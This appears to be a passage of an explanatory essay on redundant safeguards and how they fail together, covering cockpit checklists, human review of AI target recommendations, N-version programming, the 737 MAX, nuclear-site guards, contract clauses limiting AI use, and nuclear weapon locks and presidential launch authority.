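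After the crash, the manufacturer advised airlines to test the alarm before every flight, but Spanair did not require its crews to do so. In August 2008 another MD-82, flown by Spanair, took off from Madrid without its flaps extended. The alarm again failed to sound, and 154 people died. The crew had gone through their checklists, but the first officer recited the correct flap setting without checking it.

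### Saying the right answer without looking

Degani and Wiener found that some airline crews went through their checklists but lost the second check that the procedure was meant to provide. With an airline's agreement, they sat in the cockpit on 72 flights with 42 crews, without telling the pilots exactly what they were studying, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Some crews ran the checklist from memory at night, without turning on a light to read the card. The pilot reading the items often kept his eyes on the card instead of checking his colleague, and the colleague often gave the correct answer before looking. Other crews read out several items together and answered them in a batch.

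Experience contributes to the problem, because a pilot who has seen the flap lever in the right place a thousand times may see it there when it is not. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had made this kind of mistake. In August 1988 Delta flight 1141 crashed on take-off at Dallas, again without flaps. On the cockpit recording, the first officer gave the standard reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second after the second officer called "flaps", which left little time to look at anything.

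Length makes this worse. One airline's checklists for a short-haul jet had 81 items between starting the engines and take-off, and crews might go through them up to ten times a day. Degani and Wiener cite research on nuclear power plants that put the chance of missing an item at about 1% if operators could not mark off each step and 0.3% if they could. If these figures applied to a cockpit and each miss was independent, a crew would miss at least one of 81 items on about 56% of flights without marking and 22% with it. With the 13 items on one airline's Boeing 757 list, the figure without marking would be about 12%. Most misses would do no harm, because the crew would normally have set the control correctly already. But managers tend to add an item after each incident to show that they have dealt with it, and each addition makes crews more likely to skim the list.

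Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the value they see. A pilot can say "checked" without looking, but should have to read the instrument to say "altimeters 30.10". However, crews can also memorise a value that is the same on most flights, as the reply at Dallas shows. Computers can help by reading the controls directly. In a simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener describe, crews made fewer errors with a computerised list connected to the aircraft's systems than with a paper one, though they took longer.

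### Approving targets that a machine recommends

An officer who approves a target recommended by an AI system is also responding to a challenge. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that he said the Israeli military had used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Staff had reportedly checked a sample and found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

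The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful. The military has not published how long analysts took or how many recommendations they rejected, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Even if the sources were right about the 20 seconds, other officers may have reviewed the planned strike separately.

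If the sources' account is accurate, the review could catch very few of the system's errors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommended targets are misidentified and that ten of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex removes the ten, leaving 90 errors among 990 targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. The check would never catch a man whom the system has confused with a militant of the same name.

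Such a review would also lack the first protection of a cockpit checklist, which is that pilots set up the aircraft themselves and then use the list to catch their own mistakes. Here the machine selects the target, and a person has a few seconds to find fault with the choice. If the officer sees only the data the system used, he may be unable to tell that the data are wrong. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a strike approved this way would probably not count as the use of an autonomous weapon, because in the directive's terms a person had selected the target.

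More recent research suggests that people find it hard to reject a machine's advice even when they have more time. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Because the others received correct advice, the study does not show how well either group would have done without advice. Giovanni Romeo and Daniela Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of over-reliance on automated advice and found that the system's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced staff.

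In the experiment closest to a targeting decision, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to decide whether a simulated drone should fire at people it had detected, and then had a robot give an opinion chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, most volunteers changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake. Trained officers might resist bad advice better, but they may also be tired and have dozens more targets to review.

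Officers could borrow some remedies from aviation. They could write down the evidence that identifies the person, instead of clicking "approve", and record their own judgement before seeing the system's. Supervisors could insert false targets to measure how many the officers catch, as airport security does by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. These steps take time. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target can review about 48 in an eight-hour shift, while one who spends 20 seconds can approve 1,440.

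## How much protection does redundancy add?

Redundancy means having more than one safeguard against the same danger, and the protection it adds depends heavily on how often the safeguards fail together. For example, when an officer checks a recommended target against the same records the machine used, one wrong record can cause both to make the same mistake.

Suppose an alarm fails in one emergency out of 1,000. If a second alarm is equally reliable and fails independently, both will fail in one emergency out of a million (1,000 × 1,000). Independently means that the second alarm is equally likely to fail whether or not the first one does.

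On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java, and all four engines stopped within minutes. Unrelated faults would almost never stop four engines on one flight, but the ash reached all of them at once. The crew glided out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single event defeats several safeguards.

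### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers who studied the safety of nuclear reactors in the 1970s developed a simple way to allow for such events, the beta-factor model. For two similar safeguards, the chance that both fail is

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails in an emergency and *β* is the share of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate faults that happen to coincide. If *p* is 0.001 and *β* is 0.1, βp is 0.0001 and the squared term is 0.00000081. The pair fails in about one emergency out of 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence would imply.

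Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a third identical safeguard would cut the total by less than 1%. Reducing *β* from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut it by almost 90%, to about one in 91,000. Engineers reduce *β* by making the safeguards differ, for example in their power supply, location or operating principle. Designers of nuclear weapons apply the same idea to arming safeguards.

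Values of *β* between roughly 1% and 10% are common for hardware, but they are uncertain because shared failures are rare. Nobody has comparable records for policies and contracts, so any figure for them is a guess.

A safeguard that is rarely used may also have failed unnoticed by the time someone needs it, as the take-off alarm at Detroit had. If an alarm breaks on average once in ten years and a technician tests it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time. With daily tests, the figure is about 0.01%.

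### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a machine wear out at different times, but copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the success of redundant hardware does not carry over directly to software. One proposed solution was N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote on the results. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

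*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

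Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some pairs were barely redundant. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 of the million tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed every one of those 323 too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once.

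Redundancy still helped. Across all pairs with one program from each university, both programs failed on an average of about 11 tests in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. Adding the second program cut failures by a factor of more than 60, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have cut them by a factor of almost 2,000. In the beta-factor model, about 1.5% of failures were shared, which was enough to remove most of the benefit expected from independent failures.

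The specification does not seem to have caused the shared mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Some students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. Some parts of a problem may be hard, and people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

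The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

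Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. If two versions can fail together at most once in a billion hours, testers running one pair would expect to wait about 114,000 years to see a joint failure at that rate.

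Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made each one inexpensive to produce. Versions written by the same model may share more mistakes than the students' programs did, since they all draw on the same training.

### Two sensors, one of them in use

The Boeing 737 MAX seemed to have several layers of protection against a false sensor reading. It had two pilots, two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack), and two switches that cut power to the tail's trim system. But its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down if it seemed too high, acted on a reading from only one of the two sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*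 (2020).

Beyond that sensor, protection depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would react to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that this assumption followed accepted certification standards. Yet in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic", CBS News reported. Boeing had also concealed MCAS from pilots, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) recounts, so they could not prepare for it.

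On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew used the switches, but the forces on the tail made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. They restored power to the electric trim, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

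The sensor and the pilots were not independent safeguards, because the false reading also set off other warnings, which made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong. Suppose a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and pilots mishandle one emergency in 100. If the two were independent, there would be one crash in 10 million flights. But if a failed sensor confuses pilots so much that they mishandle half of these emergencies, there would be one in 200,000. A designer therefore needs to know how well pilots perform when this particular sensor has just failed. The NTSB found that the crews' responses had not matched the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment.

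Before the MAX could fly again, the US aviation regulator required MCAS to take data from both sensors. When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to stop acting. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement on Swedish railways, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned the signals red. A weapon that does not fire when its checks disagree also protects bystanders, but it may leave the soldiers using it without a defence.

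### Can extra guards make a site less secure?

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts told Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire for three reasons. Each new guard might be an accomplice of the attackers, just as each extra engine on an aircraft might catch fire. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to respond, and managers who feel protected may take more risks.

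Two bodyguards killed India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in October 1984. Both were Sikhs, and Gandhi had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that June. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites the failure to remove Sikh guards from her security unit as an example of misplaced trust in a carefully selected staff.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, later tested the model in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) by making each added guard lower every guard's chance by a fixed proportion instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that each guard's success is independent.

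| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version is the least plausible, since it implies that six guards would be useless, and many sites have far more. But the table cannot show which column is right, and Bunn notes that nobody has published data on how strong the effect is. He thinks researchers could learn something from exercises in which mock attackers raid nuclear sites with laser weapons, although guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

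Bunn also gives reasons why a larger force might work better. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if they were part of a bigger force. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among 20 would matter much less. A larger force also has enough people to make sure that nobody performs a critical task alone. But rapid hiring can mean tired guards and weaker background checks.

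Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Accomplices could make the system less secure as guards were added, and shirking made that worse, but overconfidence alone did not make security fall. The first result depends partly on the assumption that managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed as the number of guards rises. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. One critic thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and another doubted that a guard counts as a redundant component, since a single guard may be unable to do the whole job.

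The 2012 break-in at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, shows how layers can weaken each other. Early on 28 July three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, defaced the storage building and hit its wall with a hammer. The plant planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. In its Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the department's watchdog found that several safeguards had failed:

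- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months.
- An officer using a movable camera had the intruders on screen but did not notice them.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed that maintenance workers were making the noise.

Managers had accepted broken equipment because they could always send an officer to look, and they came to rely too heavily on doing so. A senior official said that this reliance, together with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. Officials received a daily list of faulty equipment but never assessed the faults' combined effect. One contractor ran the equipment and another employed the guards, which made it harder to see the whole system.

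The Y-12 break-in supports Sagan's point about complacency but is weak evidence on adding guards, because the site had been cutting its patrols. It had also left out a planned barrier, which some officials attributed to the budget. Better funding might have prevented the break-in, but inspectors sent afterwards also found a problem with how the guards were tested. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, one inspector saw a copy of a test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. The test would not have been an independent check on any guards who had already seen the questions.

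### When a clause repeats the law

The Pentagon's spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If so, a contract clause forbidding it looks redundant, and the Pentagon could reasonably ask why a supplier would insist on one. The clause might even cause trouble, because judges usually presume that every clause in a contract has some effect, so they might read one that only repeats the law as forbidding something more.

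However, two rules with the same content can fail at different times. If the law changes, a clause that names the forbidden use, like the haulage firm's limit of 90 km/h, stays in force, but a clause that only cites the law changes with it.

Suppose three measures are meant to prevent a forbidden use of an AI company's product, and each fails to stop 10% of attempts: the government's own policy, a contract clause and the company's filter. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

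Now suppose that the policy and the clause both follow the government's reading of the law, and there is a 5% chance that officials adopt a looser reading that defeats both. Each still fails 10% of the time in total, so half of its failures are shared. In the beta-factor formula, *p* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5, so the policy and clause fail together about 5.3% of the time (0.05 + 0.05²). The filter misses a tenth of those cases, so all three fail about 0.53% of the time, about five times as often as if the measures were independent.

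| Measures against the forbidden use | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Policy and filter, with no clause | 1% |
| Policy, filter and a clause that follows the government's reading | 0.53% |
| Policy, filter and a clause that fails independently | 0.1% |
| All three, if the new reading also obliges the company to remove the filter | 5% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much a clause can reduce risk. A clause that shares half its failures with the policy roughly halves the risk, while an independent one cuts it by a factor of ten. A clause that always failed together with the policy would add no protection, and it would be correct to call it redundant. The last row matters because some suppliers may have to adjust their filters when the government asks. If a change in legal interpretation can defeat all three measures, the contract has given the filter, which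 used to be separate, a cause of failure in common with the other two.

The average also doesn't show how the failures cluster. Separate mistakes let through an occasional request, but a new legal interpretation stays in force until someone reverses it. In the 0.53% example, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds if officials keep the old interpretation, and about 100 in 1,000 succeed if they adopt the looser one. Officials who want the forbidden result will also look for a single change that removes several limits, which makes shared failures more likely than they would be if faults were random.

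A contract clause that only repeats the law can still add protection by giving someone else the right to enforce it. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, and American courts may refuse to hear their claims without proof. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. A supplier suing under its contract would not have to prove that anyone was watching it. But it would have to see how the customer used its product, and be willing to risk losing the customer by complaining.

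Sagan's warning about shirking applies here too. A company might spend less on its filters because the contract already bans the use, and members of Congress might see less need for a law because companies already have such clauses in their contracts. Nobody has measured this effect for AI contracts, and at Y-12 shirking was only one of several causes.

A contract clause that repeats a legal ban is therefore worth having if it would survive the event most likely to defeat the law, or if it gives someone outside the government the means to discover a breach and the right to act on it. A ban that applies only as far as it is "consistent with applicable laws" may do neither if the supplier cannot see how its system is used. A supplier that can win only one concession would usually gain more from a fixed definition of surveillance, or from access to usage records, than from another ban on surveillance.

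## How do nuclear weapons combine locks, procedures and policy?

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never work otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If every battery commander can fire, a surprise attack on the capital cannot prevent retaliation, but hundreds of people could start a nuclear war. Keeping the warheads dismantled in a vault prevents anyone from firing one by mistake, but an enemy may destroy the vault.

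Early American bombs had a physical safeguard. Bomber crews carried the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target (Elliott, 2005, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*). From 1957 the United States built its weapons sealed and complete, which made them quicker to use but meant that anyone who held one had all its parts.

### A sentry and a loaded aircraft

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Allied pilots would drop the bombs in a war, but American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons until war began. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to a history of nuclear locks compiled by the Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin, they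 found aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with working nuclear bombs, with allied pilots in the cockpits. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, which reposts a briefing by the National Security Archive. Engineers at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, proposed putting a coded switch inside the warhead. In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the idea in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things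 a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it.

Wiesner expected that the available equipment would probably protect decisively against a deranged individual, and that it would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. Protecting a stolen weapon would need a mechanism that destroyed it when someone tampered with the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. He estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which covered all the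 weapons sent to NATO commands, including those of American units.

Officers had objected that a lock could keep a weapon from working when they needed it. Wiesner answered that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, but he accepted that they would not work without a code from a higher headquarters. He noted that commanders could address this concern by giving the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today". The lock could therefore provide tight control or almost none, depending on who held the code.

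The armed forces eventually accepted locks because locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy, while still controlling their use. But installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey quarrelled over Cyprus, the defence secretary learned that many American weapons in the region still lacked locks. Installing the rest took two more years.

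### What a coded lock does

Permissive action links are locks that keep a circuit needed to arm the weapon interrupted until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes them as able to "delay" unauthorised people while making authorised use easier. The manual treats locks as one part of a larger system of procedures, guards and safety rules.

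The earliest locks had three-digit mechanical combinations, and Elliott notes that they allowed unlimited attempts. Someone trying one combination every ten seconds would get through all 1,000 in under three hours. Later versions used six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. If a six-digit lock allowed five guesses, a thief would have one chance in 200,000. To stop a thief from wiring around the lock, engineers buried it deep inside the weapon. They later added protection that made the weapon unusable if someone tampered with it, and only the factory could then repair it. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

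Warhead locks mainly protect weapons in storage and transit. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the warheads for long-range missiles before fitting them. To launch the missiles, crews then need a separate unlock code, which arrives with the launch order.

### Two people and two votes

The two-person rule divides the ability to use a nuclear weapon between two people. In the versions Lewis and Tertrais describe, two people may have to act at the same time, each may hold half of a code, or an officer with a separate reporting line may have to verify the order. Some countries may run one chain of command for launchers and another for warheads. All nuclear-armed states except North Korea, about which little is known, claim to use some version of the rule.

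The designers of Minuteman missile launch centres placed the switches so that one officer could not operate both. Blair and colleagues write that ten officers control a squadron of 50 missiles and that launching takes two "votes", each from a crew of two. Some invented figures help explain this arrangement. Suppose that each crew has a 70% chance of surviving an attack and receiving its orders, and a 0.1% chance each year of being willing to launch without permission. Suppose also that the crews survive or go wrong independently. The table counts a launch as possible whenever enough crews are willing in the same year.

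| Who must act | Chance that a valid order can be carried out | Yearly chance of an unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, with no others | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any one of five crews | 99.8% | 1 in 200 |
| Both of two crews | 49% | 1 in 1 million |
| Any two of five crews | 97% | 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring votes from two of five crews makes an unauthorized launch less likely than relying on a single crew, and makes it more likely that a valid order is carried out. This comes closest to escaping the always/never dilemma, but it works only if the crews fail independently. An attack on communications could cut off all five crews, and a convincing false order could mislead all of them, so the codes that prove an order's origin matter as much as the number of people.

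Procedures can also fail because everyone assumes that someone else has checked. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several teams had skipped required checks. The warheads' safety devices and locks did not depend on those checks, so the locks protected the misplaced warheads just as they would have protected stolen ones.

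### The last switch at Goldsboro

A code does not protect against accidents, which can supply electricity to a weapon without anyone intending to use it. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. One bomb fell freely and broke apart in a field, while the other descended by parachute and landed almost intact. The break-up had pulled out the second bomb's arming rods, as a deliberate release would, and most of the arming sequence followed, but a cockpit switch controlled by the crew was still set to "safe".

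In a 1969 memorandum that became public in 2013, Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the aircraft's break-up could plausibly have moved the switch and caused a nuclear explosion. Officials had said at the time of the accident that the bombs were unarmed and there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Defenders of the design can point out that the switch worked, and that it was the safeguard that indicated whether the crew wanted to use the bomb. Most of the other safeguards detected that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, so they let the sequence continue, as would be expected.

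That defence is right about the switch but weakens the claim that the bomb had several layers of protection. If the aircraft broke up, the safeguards that detected a release would all fail together, so the bomb had little more than one real barrier. How close it came to exploding depends on the chance of a short circuit in exactly the right wires, which nobody has been able to estimate with much confidence. The state of the other bomb is also disputed. Searchers found its switch showing "arm", which investigators attributed to impact damage. According to Columbia University's history, the conventional explosives in one of the bombs went off, but according to the Pentagon's official summary of the accident, there was no explosion.

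Later weapons are better protected against Jones's short circuit. Engineers enclose the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can reach those parts only through two "strong links", switches that stay open unless they receive the right input. One needs a signal deliberately sent by an operator, and the other needs the motions of a proper flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Elliott explains that the operator's signal usually consists of 24 steps in a set order, and a single mistake locks the switch. With two possibilities at each step, there are about 16.8 million sequences. Lightning or a damaged cable is very unlikely to produce the right one, whereas a burst of current might have moved the switch at Goldsboro.

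"Weak links" protect against a fire or crash that destroys the barrier. They are essential parts that fail early, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail while the strong links still hold. The weapon is then useless, which is acceptable because nobody would want to use it after a fire.

Tests and analysis suggest that a single strong link fails to isolate the weapon in fewer than one accident in 1,000. The safety standard is one in a million, so designers use two strong links, built differently to make it unlikely that one accident defeats both. The signal for a strong link is usually not secret, because it only has to be unlike anything an accident could produce. The coded lock is what keeps out a thief.

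### Submarines without codes

Britain's Trident submarines have no locks that require a code from shore. If an order comes, officers on board check that it is genuine, the captain turns a key, and the weapon engineer officer pulls a trigger. Together they could physically launch the missiles without an order. The Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, which it withdrew in 1998, had even less protection. The BBC's Newsnight reported in 2007 that one person could arm them with a key like a bicycle lock's.

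In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, urged ministers to install American-style locks. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might "act in defiance of their clear orders". There are better arguments against the locks than this reply, which sounds like institutional pride. Missile submarines spend months hidden at sea, where terrorists cannot easily reach them and no ally has custody of them. Radio messages reach them slowly and with difficulty. Britain usually has only one on patrol, so if an attack destroyed the government before it could send a code, the deterrent could become useless. Each prime minister leaves a handwritten letter in the submarines' safes with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

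The US Navy gave similar reasons for doing without warhead locks at sea, and relied on a procedure that involved several keys and much of the crew. But since the 1990s, a submarine's senior officers have needed a code sent in the launch order to retrieve the firing key from its safe. The arguments about capture and communications therefore did not permanently persuade the US Navy. Britain still has a stronger case for not requiring a code from shore, because the United States has other submarines, bombers and missiles if one submarine does not receive its order.

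The safety record does not show which navy is right. Britain has kept a missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969, with no publicly known attempt at an unauthorised launch. But even if the chance of such an attempt were 5% every year, which no government would accept, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 57 years.

### Eight zeros

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, ordered coded locks on the Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who co-wrote *Right of Launch*, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had the locks installed but set every code to 00000000 so that nothing would delay a launch. According to Blair, the checklist required crews to make sure that the panel showed only zeros, and the locks restrained no one until the Air Force activated them properly in 1977.

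In a written answer to Congress, which Foreign Policy magazine reported in January 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair stood by his account. Columbia University's history and Elliott both present the claim as fact, but they came after Blair published it and add no clear evidence of their own. Elliott points out that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual types of warhead lock. This is a minor objection, because the code may have belonged to the missile's launch system and not to the warhead.

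The records remain closed, so outsiders can only compare the testimony of Blair, who served in the launch centres, with the Air Force's denial. If Blair was right, the two-person rule was the main barrier to an unauthorised launch by a Minuteman crew for more than a decade, while the defence secretary believed that there was also a lock. Strategic Air Command would have had an obvious motive, since it cared mostly that the missiles would always launch when ordered. Any commander who could choose the code could choose one that everyone knew.

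### When the president gives the order

All these measures allow the weapons to work when the president gives the order, and no other official has to agree to it. The president carries a card of codes to prove their identity to the duty officer at the Pentagon, and the order then goes directly to the crews. Blair and colleagues estimate that land-based missile crews need two to seven minutes to launch and submarine crews need 15 to 20.

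No law sets out this procedure either. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) dates the arrangement to 10 August 1945, when President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. It became formal policy in 1948. Truman wanted to restrain the generals, and in the early Cold War they often seemed to be the danger. One officer later said he had worried that General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, "was not stable". Since then, critics have more often hoped that the generals would restrain the president.

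This hope relies on soldiers' duty to disobey unlawful orders. Wellerstein doubts that it would work. A president who made a terrible decision in a real crisis, perhaps on the advice of aggressive officials, might give an order that looked normal. Military lawyers also review the standard strike plans in advance, which makes an order to carry out one of them harder to call illegal. At a 2017 Senate hearing on the question, witnesses could not describe a formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that the White House called this false, that nobody has corroborated it, and that the chairman advises the president but has no formal power to veto a launch.

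The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. A missile launched from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, and weapons in known silos might not survive. Supporters also argue that an enemy might doubt a threat that several people had to agree to carry out, or might try to kill one of them. Wellerstein accepts that these concerns matter but suggests requiring two civilians to agree, except in defined emergencies, when one could decide. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take countries with collective decisions less seriously. Speed matters much less when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, since there is usually time to consult others.

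The locks restrain crews less once a war has begun. A president who orders a limited strike can release codes for only the chosen missiles, but may also release codes for others in case a missile fails or communications break down. Blair and colleagues describe a universal code that would let every crew fire all its weapons. Changing the codes afterwards takes about a day at a missile base, and submarines may need days or weeks to reach port. Until then, the crews could launch without a further order. For this reason, Blair and colleagues want the United States to rely less on plans for limited nuclear war. The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, as telling senators that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options.

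### Proposals to limit the president

Lewis and Tertrais propose that, when time allows, the president should have to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before using nuclear weapons. None of them would have a veto, so this modest change would not stop a determined president, but it would ensure that someone had a chance to object. The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would go further by requiring additional certification before some strikes.

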